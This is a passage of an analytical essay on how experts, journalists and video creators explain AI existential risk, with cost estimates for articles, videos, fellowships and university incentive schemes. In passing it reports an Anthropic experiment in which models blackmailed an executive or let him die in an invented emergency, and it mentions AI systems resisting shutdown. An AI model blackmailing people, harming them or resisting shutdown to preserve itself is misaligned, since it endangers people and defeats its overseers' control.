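The site needed very little of experts' time, because its writers worked mainly from published research. In its 2023 funding request, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the AISafety.info team named Miles as quality control manager and said it intended to increase contact with experts. It also admitted that the site could do harm if common views in AI safety turned out to be wrong, or if it convinced readers that AI will be powerful but not that alignment is hard. Writers who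 work only from published papers can't do much about the first risk, because researchers often share doubts in conversation that they leave out of their papers.

### *AI 2027*: forecasters and a professional writer

Forecasters rather than writers started *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun for jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction* that he began it with Eli Lifland, and that Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean joined later. They wrote one period at a time. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games for inspiration, with people acting out what governments and companies might do.

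They had a draft by December 2024 and sent it to many people, more than 100 of whom left comments. The team spent the next couple of months dealing with the comments and building a website, while the popular blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo says the events in the story remained the forecasters' best guess.

Alexander describes a smaller role for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He says he was a part-time volunteer who deserves no credit for the forecast and did less than half of the writing and publicity. Both accounts can be true if the others wrote most of the text, including the long research supplements, and he mainly reworked the story.

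Kokotajlo estimates that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work. That is at least 4,500 hours, though much of it must have gone into forecasting. Few experts could spend that long. He thought dozens of people could have written his earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, but "they're busy with their jobs, basically". He added that nobody can criticise people later for predictions they never wrote down. His team's contest for other scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of them poor.

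Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Adding details makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

The date in the title shows how a caveat can get lost even when experts control the text. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would start to improve itself explosively had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members expected it even later. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander explained this when he introduced the scenario, but a reader who saw only the title would not know it. Kokotajlo said some people did think the team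 was more confident than it was.

In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critic complains that only readers already invested in AI safety would finish the story thinking safety was its most important part. The critic suspects that rewriting the story to be entertaining overemphasized a thriller about an arms race with China. But if Kokotajlo is right about who decided what happens in the story, the arms race was already in the forecasters' draft, and Alexander could only have made it more gripping.

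### How journalists find and check experts

Sun told Kokotajlo that a great deal of journalism and policy depends on who is willing to answer the phone and explain something. A reporter covering a new paper usually calls one of its authors, then looks for an outside expert who can judge its quality. Reporters find these experts through the paper's references, earlier news stories, university press offices and social media. On a deadline, they tend to go back to people who answered quickly and spoke clearly last time, so a few experts get most of the calls.

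Science media centres help reporters find experts faster. The British centre, a charity, opened in 2002. When a science story breaks or a journal is about to publish something newsworthy, its staff ask suitable experts for short written comments and send them to reporters, along with any interests the experts have declared. It also holds briefings where reporters can question several experts together. Australia, New Zealand and Germany have similar centres, and in the United States a service called SciLine puts reporters in touch with scientists.

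This is one of the easiest ways for an expert to engage with the public. A paragraph might take half an hour, many newspapers can use it, and written comments are harder to misquote. In May 2023 the British centre collected experts' reactions to the one-sentence statement on extinction. But a paragraph can only react to the news, and two quotes that disagree won't be enough for a reader to learn why an AI system might resist being switched off. Some journalists also dislike the centres because ready-made quotes make it easy for reporters to stop looking for their own sources.

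A reporter can check an expert by finding out whether they have published on the exact subject, who pays them, and what others in the field think of their work. These checks are harder with AI risk than with most sciences. Some independent researchers have no papers, and the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that sell them. Experts also disagree so much that a reporter can make an article alarming or reassuring by choosing whom to call.

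Most news organisations don't let sources read an article before it appears, since sources might try to soften it. Many reporters will read quotes back or check a technical passage, though, and some magazines employ fact-checkers who phone everyone in the story. Experts who give interviews spend little time but give up control of the text. In the earlier invented example, the university researcher faced £3,000 of lost time and £500 of expected losses for writing an introduction alone. A two-hour interview would cost only £100 of lost time, so if the expected losses stayed at £500, they would make up five sixths of the total cost instead of a seventh. Offering to read back the quotes would therefore do more to persuade this researcher than promising to keep the call short.

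The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, trains reporters instead of helping them find experts. Its fellows study how AI works and then spend months in a newsroom, such as *TIME*'s. A reporter who already knows what reward hacking is can ask better questions in a shorter interview, and is harder for a company to mislead. The training also helps with every later article. Several of Tarbell's donors worry about existential risk, so critics may doubt that the training is neutral, though the newsroom's editors decide what to print.

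### The price of a viewer-minute

Successful videos reach far more people than most articles do, but they can be expensive. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out how much viewing a dollar buys. Both were involved with Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, including videos. Abramovitch and Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) counts viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. It adjusts them for quality and divides by cost:

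(views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ dollars

If creators didn't supply their own data, Abramovitch generally assumed that the average viewer watched a third of a video. The dollar figures include the value of the creator's unpaid time, minus any income from advertisements and sponsors.

The three Qs are judgements. Qa is the quality of the audience, set at 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or talent. Abramovitch suggested it might be a billion for an audience of only the US president. Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys something important, with an average Robert Miles video set at 1. Qm is the alignment of the message, and runs from −1 to 1 depending on how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear.

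One commenter tried the first half of the formula on *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It had 507,000 views, and the commenter used the $20,000 prize it had won in place of its cost, which they didn't know:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

The weights can change this result completely. With a Qa of 4, a Qf of 0.5 and a Qm of 1, the film scores 456. Someone who thought its message was the exact opposite of the truth would set Qm to −1 and get −456, meaning each dollar did harm. Donors who already agree with each other can use the formula to choose between videos, but nobody else can use it to work out which videos are good.

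Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the world's average income to watch for 10 minutes, or buy about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising. AI Species, a channel by Drew Spartz, and *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, ranked highest. Both earned money from their videos. The podcast had cost roughly $750,000 and brought in $500,000, so subtracting its income from its cost tripled its score.

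Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had the most views but ranked eighth because the formula divides by spending. It spent $4,395,132, more than all the other channels combined, so its low score doesn't mean its explanations are bad. Expensive videos aren't always a poor use of money, either. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent far more per video than most others and still did well.

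Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, gives fuller figures for that channel. Its first video retold *AI 2027*. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, which works out at 525 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weights. The second was about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It cost slightly more and managed about 144. The same team with nearly the same budget got results that differed by a factor of more than three, so one video is a poor guide to the next. (Viewers watched 29% of the first video and 35% of the second on average, close to Abramovitch's assumption of a third.)

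Several creators disputed their scores. Michaël Trazzi said the study had underestimated viewing of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten and overstated their cost. With his own figures, the clips' score rose from 18 to 389. The study had credited Robert Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of about $1 million. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that people had watched at least 121 million minutes if his appearances on another channel were counted. His figures would raise the result from 32 viewer-minutes per dollar to about 400, though part of the difference comes from leaving out the value of years of unpaid work, which Abramovitch meant to include. Funders shouldn't use figures that can change this much to decide who gets a grant, and Abramovitch didn't want the study to cause large shifts in funding.

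### Watching, acting and understanding

Another commenter objected to counting minutes at all, because the hundredth minute probably matters much less to a viewer than the first. Trazzi's TikTok clips got the most views per dollar, with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 5 for Rational Animations. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video of a minute or less. Spartz added that advertisers pay roughly 10 to 100 times less for views of short videos, which suggests that they don't expect such viewers to do much either.

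Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) argues that the study should have counted actions if action is what matters. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video that urged viewers to email their political representatives and showed that sending an email took 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi had heard that a collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

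Counting emails suits a campaign, but it is a bad way to judge an explanation. One viewer can send an email in 17 seconds without having understood anything, while another may follow the whole argument, sensibly decide that the proposed law is a bad idea, and send nothing. The founder of another group, the Existential Risk Observatory, reported that on average 22% of people in its surveys changed their minds about existential risk after seeing an article or video. That figure is more relevant, but it measures persuasion rather than understanding.

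Measuring understanding would take more work. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch either the explainer or an unrelated video, then ask them a week later to explain the main idea and the best objection to it. Dividing the explainer's cost by the number of extra people who could do so would give a cost per person who understood. Without such a test, donors will tend to pay for minutes watched, because those are easy to count. Messinger admits that AI in Context doesn't know whether its videos change what anyone does. The team's estimates of the value of an hour of watching range from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading the charity's website.

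### Teaching creators about AI

People soon used Chen and Abramovitch's figures to argue for training more video makers. In 2025 Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, used an estimate of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a three-month paid fellowship for twenty creators.

Such programmes were running by 2026. The Frame Fellowship took about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). During the fellowship, 60% of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe. Most of the fellows were new to the subject. One of them, Janet Oganah, posted mostly about AI and work to an audience that was about 70% women and included many viewers from the African diaspora.

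Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told the fellows that there was now plenty of research and the field needed people to translate it. He had learned to explain his own work by talking to strangers in bars and airports, who didn't know terms like "mesa-optimizers". Many experts could use his method to overcome the curse of knowledge without joining a programme.

Creators also already have an audience, which experts and charities usually lack. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views, while an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. But paying for an explanation doesn't guarantee that the presenter will agree with it. The show's star, Hank Green, still said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

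The second programme was much looser. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved to Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026) describes the rules. Fellows had to post at least one video of 15 seconds or more every day, and anyone who missed a day had to leave. The videos could be about anything as long as they were not carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. The organisers worked hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to mention AI.

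Yet the fellows who did discuss the danger converged on one message. Transformer's reporter, Celia Ford, watched hundreds of their videos and never saw one that argued against taking existential risk seriously, although an organiser said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make one. Posters that fellows made for a protest that month included "Even the CEOs will die". Ford's viewing was not a systematic study, and creators who found the fear silly may have been less likely to apply. But fellows also lived for a month among people who took the risk seriously, and well-known believers such as Yudkowsky visited. One organiser admitted that fellows who think the organisers are cool have an incentive to agree with them. If donors want viewers to hear how experts disagree, they will probably have to invite some sceptics to teach.

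The bootcamp also showed how much a good intermediary can add. The blogger Andy Masley had written a long essay against exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use, which got 452 likes. One of the fellows, Avisha NessAiver, made a TikTok video on the same subject that got more than 6 million views, then a second with the nuances the first had left out. Some of the first video's viewers probably didn't see the second.

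### How errors enter, and what it costs to catch them

Errors in science news can start in the university's press release, before a journalist is involved. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. A third of the releases overstated cause and effect. When a release did so, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Scientists normally see a press release about their work before it goes out, so they can prevent many of these errors without talking to a journalist.

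Later errors often come from whoever is trying to attract an audience. Spartz told the Frame fellows that a video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Spartz hadn't made anything up, because the paper does describe models that let an executive die in an invented emergency. But people who saw only the title could not know that no real person was in danger.

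An expert who reviews the script can ask for an early line saying that the whole thing was a simulation. They can also notice a missing condition, a result that later work has overturned, or a fringe opinion presented as the field's view. AI in Context asks technical advisers for comments on its scripts and gets any necessary sign-offs from them before launch. Comments are most useful at the script stage, when a mistake takes a minute to fix. After filming, the team may have to record a new voiceover or rent a studio again.

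An adviser who signs off on a video may not have read the title or thumbnail text that most people see. AI in Context keeps changing its titles and thumbnails for days and weeks after launch to see which ones attract the most clicks, and Messinger calls this crucial to the success of the first video. An adviser could ask to approve a list of possible titles in advance.

Reviewing takes far less time than writing. The AI in Context team spent around 450 hours on its first video, and Messinger doesn't say how many hours the advisers spent. Suppose a careful review takes five hours, with three to read the script and comment, one for a call and one for the revised version. That would cost the worried researcher from the earlier example £2,000, while the hours spent writing an introduction would alone cost £24,000.

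The review would cost the university researcher £250. The researcher values £1 of benefit to the public at 5p, so even with no private gain, the review is worth doing if it benefits viewers by more than £5,000 in total. That is less than a tenth of a penny per view for the first AI in Context video, which had 8.9 million views. But most videos have a tiny fraction of that audience, and an expert who gets a request from an unknown creator can't tell whether the video will be widely watched.

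Reviewers also risk their reputations. If the credits thank an expert by name, colleagues may blame that expert for mistakes that the creator refused to fix. Anonymous reviewers avoid this but get no public credit for their help.

These requests add up because they go to the same few people. If the 100 commenters on *AI 2027* spent two hours each, their comments took 200 hours in total, more than three times what the solo introduction would take. An expert who agreed to one five-hour review a week would spend about 14% of their working year on reviews. Creators can take less of experts' time by sending three specific questions instead of a whole script, or by learning the subject well enough to catch most mistakes themselves. Messinger thinks it has been really valuable that Aric Floyd, who presents AI in Context, understands the material deeply and has formed his own opinions about it.

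## Changing what experts are paid, credited and protected for

Editors, reporters and video makers all need an expert's time, and most offer little in return. Employers, funders and governments could offer more. In the earlier inequality, promotion rules and prizes raise the private gain, G, and paid time lowers what an hour costs the expert, w. Training is supposed to reduce the hours needed, h, and protection from abuse or dismissal reduces the expected losses, L.

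### Credit and the Research Excellence Framework

The Royal Society's *Recommendations* of 2026 include counting public engagement in university hiring, promotions and workloads. The Society also wants national research assessments to compare how well universities support engagement, with more funding for those that reach a set standard.

Britain pays universities partly for their effects outside academia. Every few years, expert panels grade university research in the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The results help decide who gets about £2 billion of public money a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team that runs the next round. Since 2014 the panels have also graded these outside effects, called impact, which departments describe in short case studies. Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski (2026) told universities in *REF 2029 Town Hall* that the exercise "inevitably drives behaviour".

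A lot of money is at stake. NCCPE's *REF 2029* (2026), a briefing from the National Co-ordinating Centre for Public Engagement, lists the weights for the next round: 55% for contributions to knowledge, 25% for engagement and impact, and 20% for strategy, people and the research environment. A quarter of £2 billion is £500 million a year. Universities submitted more than 6,000 case studies to the last round, so an average one would be worth roughly £80,000 a year. (In practice a highly graded one brings in far more than a poor one.)

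But that money goes to the university, and the rules give it little reason to pass any on to someone who writes an occasional article. A department with 30 researchers must submit exactly three case studies, so its head will want to find and support three big successes and can ignore everyone else's popular writing.

The rules also exclude many useful explanations of AI risk. Under the REF 2029 (2025) guidance published last December, public engagement counts only if it draws substantially on the department's own research. The department would get no credit for a professor's explanation of how companies test their models if the professor had done none of the testing. Research that someone did before joining the university doesn't count either, so a professor who came from OpenAI can't base a case study on work done there. Research by students alone is also excluded. The department also has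 to show that the engagement changed something, such as the public's understanding, and page views can't prove that.

Rewarding impact seems to have only slightly changed what universities report. REF 2021 cites an estimate that around 45% of the 2014 case studies mentioned public engagement, and NCCPE's *Review of the REF 2021 Impact Case studies* (2024) found a small increase in the next round. Many academics said their universities had discouraged them from submitting such case studies in 2014. That caution was probably unnecessary, since NCCPE (2024) could identify 32% of the 2014 case studies that mentioned public engagement at least three times as having earned one of the top two grades, compared with 35% of all the 2014 case studies.

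Some subjects responded much more than others. *Reviewing public engagement with physics and engineering in REF2021* (Manners, Grand and Rex, 2024) found that 46% of physics case studies mentioned public engagement. The 2014 figure was 18%, though a change in reporting makes the two hard to compare. In engineering only 5% mentioned it, and most of those were about influencing government or professional standards. The reward was the same in both fields, but engineers have other ways to show impact, such as products that people use. Computer scientists do too, though the review did not cover their departments. A department whose software is widely used can show impact without having a professor who writes for the public.

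The reviewers also found very little good evidence that the engagement had worked. They counted six strong examples in physics and one in engineering, but most case studies contained little or no information about evaluation. Departments rarely tested whether people had learned anything, even with this much money at stake.

### The Beacons and the case for change from the top

Another approach is to change how a whole university thinks about public engagement. In 2008 British funders launched the Beacons for Public Engagement, six centres that brought together 20 universities with museums, businesses, charities and media organisations. The funding was £9.2 million over four years (Williams, 2012, *Tinkering produces converted Catalysts*). Divided equally, that would have given each university £115,000 a year, enough for two or three members of staff.

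The literature review that accompanied the survey by Hamlyn and colleagues concluded that universities do change when someone puts time and money into engagement. But it was hard to tell what had caused the change, because each Beacon had evaluated itself differently. Beacon for Wales, for example, reported significant advances, 27 funded projects and more than 35,000 contact hours with the public. The project and hour counts measure activity and don't show what would have happened without the money. The review also found that researchers' overall participation in public engagement had been roughly stable in recent years, a period that included the Beacons and the first REF to reward impact.

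Eight universities received further money from 2012 to 2015 to build on the Beacons' work. The Open University's *An Open Research University* (2015) covers one of these projects, which included an award scheme and a promotion route for knowledge exchange (sharing research with people outside the university). A promotion route acts directly on G and lasts after the project money runs out. The Open University reported that, across all eight projects, change had to come from senior leaders, middle managers and ordinary researchers, as well as from funders and the public. Middle managers matter because a head of department can still ask only about papers even if the vice-chancellor publicly praises popular writing.

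Burns, Holden and colleagues (2021) put more weight on top-down influence in *From intent to implementation*. They surveyed 110 life scientists in 2018 and found that 77% thought their institution encouraged them to involve the public in research, but only 32% had done so. The best predictor of having involved the public was having ever applied for funding or ethical approval on a form that asked about public involvement (odds ratio 6.36). If 20% of the scientists who had never been asked had involved the public, that ratio would imply about 61% among those who had been asked.

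Burns and colleagues concluded from this that incentives and infrastructure set from above appear to work best. The evidence is thin. The sample was small and came partly from a network devoted to good scientific practice, and the plausible range for the odds ratio is 2.3 to 17.5. Scientists who already work with patients may also be more likely to apply to funders who ask about such work. The survey was also about involvement, in which members of the public help to shape or carry out research, rather than about writing for the public. A similar question on an AI grant form might lead applicants to write an article, or only to promise one in the application.

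Even among these mostly enthusiastic scientists, 40% opposed making public involvement a condition of funding. Only 30% clearly supported it, and half of those wanted it only for publicly funded projects.

### Paid time

The Royal Society also wants research funders to publish annual targets for the share of their budgets that they spend on engagement. If even 1% of a £500,000 grant went to engagement, that £5,000 would pay for 100 hours of writing at £50 an hour, more than enough for the introduction in the earlier example. But the Society would like some of this money to go to teams on projects lasting several years, which suits a travelling exhibition better than one researcher writing an article.

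A university can also excuse a researcher from teaching a course to make time for public writing, but it cannot see how the researcher uses that time. If promotion still depends on papers, the researcher has good reason to write another paper instead. Funders can avoid this by paying for a particular piece of writing. The Public Scholars programme of the US National Endowment for the Humanities, for example, has paid authors $5,000 a month, for up to a year, to write non-fiction books for general readers. A historian of computing could have applied, but not a machine learning researcher without a humanities project.

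Paying experts for their writing time helps less when they think their research is urgent. In the example, the worried researcher needed more than £3,700 on top of the existing gains to write alone. A grant covering 60 hours at £50, the part of each hour's value that goes to the researcher, would provide only £3,000. The rest of the loss is research the world doesn't get, which a salary payment can't replace. A donor might do better to hire an assistant to keep the experiments running while the researcher writes.

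### Prizes and contests

Donors concerned about AI have paid for several contests, with mixed results. In 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 for short arguments, some only a sentence long, that would persuade people to take the danger seriously. Critics on LessWrong objected that it paid for persuasive arguments instead of true ones, and only for arguments on one side. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's dangers, ran a contest for creative work that teaches people about superintelligence. The winner was *Writing Doom*, a film that found a public audience.

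The largest sums have gone to writing for specialists. Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest split $225,000 among six of 135 entries, looking for essays that might change the funder's own views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The judges wanted new considerations, and an introduction to known research is not meant to offer any.

A basic weakness of contests is that the expected pay is too low to attract busy experts. If 100 equally good writers compete for $10,000, each can expect $100, or about $3 an hour for an article that takes 30 hours. People with spare time may still enter for practice or fun, but someone who values an hour at £400 won't, especially since a rejected entry brings nothing unless another publisher takes it.

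A prize for published work is less risky for the author, who has had readers even if the work doesn't win. The Royal Society's annual prize for popular science books works this way. A similar award for introductions to AI risk could include sceptics and a few school-leavers among its judges. Having the award on a CV might be worth more to the winner than the money, because a promotion committee that can't judge popular writing can still recognise a respected prize.

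Honours can motivate people even when they bring no money or career benefit. Jana Gallus randomly gave awards to new volunteers on the German-language Wikipedia (*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, 2017). The award was just a notice on their user page, but it raised the share who were still editing a month later by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted a year. The volunteers used pseudonyms and weren't professors, but they were writing explanations for the public.

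### Training and support staff

Universities often offer training as a remedy because it's cheap and uncontroversial, but researchers don't seem to get much of it. Burchell, Sheppard and Chambers report that 79% of the British researchers surveyed in 2015 had received no formal training in public engagement in the previous five years, and 47% hadn't been offered any, though probably more than 90% of institutions provide it.

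Those who had training took part more, perhaps because training gives people confidence, or because people who plan to give a public talk sign up for a course first. In *Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training* (2021), Margaret Rubega and colleagues tested whether training makes people clearer. Science students took a semester-long course, and audiences rated how well they explained a scientific idea before and after. The trained students improved very slightly, no more than matched students who hadn't taken the course. The ratings varied so much that the audiences barely agreed on what good communication was.

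This was only one course, and the students gave short spoken explanations instead of writing articles, but the result suggests spending less on workshops and more on help with actual work. An expert may learn more from an editor's comments on a draft than from a day of general advice. The Royal Society recommends investing in support staff as well as training, so that researchers with little time can do more. In the next REF, universities can name such staff in their case studies, although the panels won't grade that part.

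### Protection

For experts worried about abuse, the Royal Society recommends that organisations adopt harassment policies and make specific people responsible for helping scientists who are attacked online. Having those people in place matters at least as much as the policy, because a researcher who receives hundreds of hostile messages needs to know whom to call, and may need help hiding a home address or talking to the police. The Netherlands went further in 2022, when its universities and national science bodies opened WetenschapVeilig ("Safe Science"), a shared service for researchers who face threats.

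Nobody seems to have tested whether such services make researchers more willing to speak. The services probably matter most in the rare cases where L is very large, since they do nothing about scornful colleagues or misleading headlines.

The Royal Society also says that employers should encourage, train and recognise industry scientists who speak openly. This could help people at AI companies, but the recommendation is limited to speaking about "the important role of industry science", and the examples include presenting at school open days. In a companion recommendation, the Society asks businesses in fields such as AI to address the public's concerns, partly to improve "social acceptance" of the technology. A company could follow both recommendations and still stop an employee from explaining why they are worried about its newest model.

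A more useful rule would cover the writing itself. A company could let staff explain any published research without approval, provided they reveal nothing confidential and say they are speaking for themselves. If it insists on reviewing drafts, it could promise an answer within a week and treat silence as consent. This rule would be easy for the company to follow, and it would remove much of the uncertainty that stops people from starting an article. An employer determined to dismiss someone could still find another reason.

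### How rewards can go wrong

The number of articles is the easiest thing to reward, and people respond by writing more. In the 1990s the Australian government began tying some university funding to publication counts. The bibliometrician Linda Butler found in 2003 that Australian academics then published more, with the biggest growth in less cited journals. Other researchers later disputed this, arguing that the quality of Australian research had risen. Popular articles would be even easier to produce in large numbers than papers, particularly with a language model's help. Rewarding views instead would encourage alarming titles.

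Rewards can also push the wrong people into writing. Donald accepts that some people are better than others at engaging with lay people. The Royal Society's *Executive summary* acknowledges that not all researchers are equipped for public engagement, and favours supporting those who want to do it. If every grant required a popular article, reluctant authors would produce dull or misleading ones, and editors would spend their time on those. It would be better to let a research group decide who writes, and to credit the others for checking the draft.

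Payment may make readers suspicious too. An expert who accepts money from a campaign group to explain existential risk can look like a paid advocate, even if the group never sees the text. The same goes for a sceptic with a grant from an AI company. Disclosing the funding helps readers judge the text, but it doesn't remove the doubt. A funder can reduce the problem by agreeing to pay before it knows what the author will conclude, and by paying people who disagree with it. The AI Safety Arguments Competition, by contrast, rewarded arguments for only one conclusion.

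Psychologists also worry that paying people to do something they already want to do will make them want to do it less. In a review of 128 experiments, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task generally chose to spend less time on it afterwards. Praise tended to have the opposite effect.

Small payments can even reduce effort while people are receiving them. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, gave Israeli students 50 questions from an IQ test. All of them received a fixed sum for coming, and some were also offered money for each correct answer:

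| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

The same thing could happen to the university researcher in the earlier example, who would write if given an editor's help and a £150 fee, with £100 to spare. Concern for readers (an a of 0.05) contributed £1,000 to the gains. If being paid made the article feel like a commercial job and lowered a to 0.04, that contribution would drop to £800. The £200 loss would outweigh the £150 fee, and the gains would be £100 too small for the researcher to write.

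These experiments mostly involved students or children doing puzzles and other short tasks, often for trivial sums. Experts who write about AI risk usually want readers to understand something, and they still have that reason to write when a magazine pays them $200. Evidence from blood donation is also more reassuring. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) looked at 19 incentives for donors that researchers had tested in the field, and 18 increased donations.

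Paying experts may do little to get them to write for the public, because signed articles are very public. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier found that paying people made them work harder for a charity in private but had little effect in public, where others might think they were doing it for the money. This is a reason to give experts help that doesn't look like income, such as an editor, an assistant or a lighter teaching load.

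In the most relevant experiment, which offered no money, Yan Chen and colleagues emailed nearly 4,000 academic economists to ask whether they would comment on Wikipedia articles in their field. *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* reports that 45% agreed when simply asked to do this small, well-defined job. Economists were 13% more likely to agree when told that the article might cite their work and that Wikipedia would acknowledge them. However, reviewing an article takes much less time than writing one.

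### Reaching company staff and independent researchers

The REF and university promotion rules don't apply to researchers at AI companies. Their employers could count writing for the public in performance reviews or set aside a few days a year for it, but a company will probably be more willing to reward articles that make it look good. Outside fees are of limited use because these researchers are well paid and may need permission to accept them. An outside prize could still give them a reason to ask their managers for time to write. But clear permission to write probably matters more to them than any reward.

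Independent researchers, by contrast, can write what they like but have little money or institutional support. Their donors could add a few thousand dollars to each research grant for anyone who wants to explain the results to the public. They could also state that a good explanation will help the next application, which would cost nothing and would matter to someone who has to reapply within a year. Donors could also pay for a shared service to deal with harassment and legal threats, which no independent researcher can afford alone. But these measures would make researchers depend even more on the same few donors, including for protection if they annoy somebody powerful.

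### Paying experts or paying intermediaries

A donor funding explanations of AI risk can pay experts to write them or pay someone else to do most of the work. The better choice depends mainly on what the expert's time is worth.

Take the 4,000-word introduction again. The expert needs 60 hours to write it alone, or 30 with an editor, who costs about £1,000. That editor's rate is £40 an hour. Suppose a professional writer at the same rate takes 100 hours to learn the subject and write the piece, and the expert gives a two-hour interview and spends five hours checking the draft. The total cost, including the value of the expert's time, would be:

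| Who writes | University researcher (£50 an hour) | Worried researcher (£400 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | £3,000 | £24,000 |
| Expert with an editor | £2,500 | £13,000 |
| Professional writer, with the expert's help | £4,350 | £6,800 |

Writing with an editor is cheapest for the university researcher, because a professional writer costs more than the time saved is worth. For the worried researcher, hiring a writer is much cheaper. If the writer earned the $2,500 a month that AISafety.info paid its fellows, 100 hours would cost about £1,300, and hiring a writer would be the cheapest choice for both researchers. It isn't clear that many good writers would work for that.

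The table assumes all the versions are equally good, but they may not be. An expert can include doubts and failed experiments that a writer would not think to ask about. If that made the worried researcher's own article worth at least £6,200 more to readers, nearly a third of the £20,000 benefit assumed earlier, it would justify the extra cost of writing it with an editor. But a professional may write so much better that their version is worth more to readers.

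Donors don't see most of these costs. The worried researcher will write without a fee once an editor helps, so that article costs the donor £1,000, while the writer's would cost £4,000. But the researcher's article takes up 23 more hours of alignment research time, which the donor isn't charged for.
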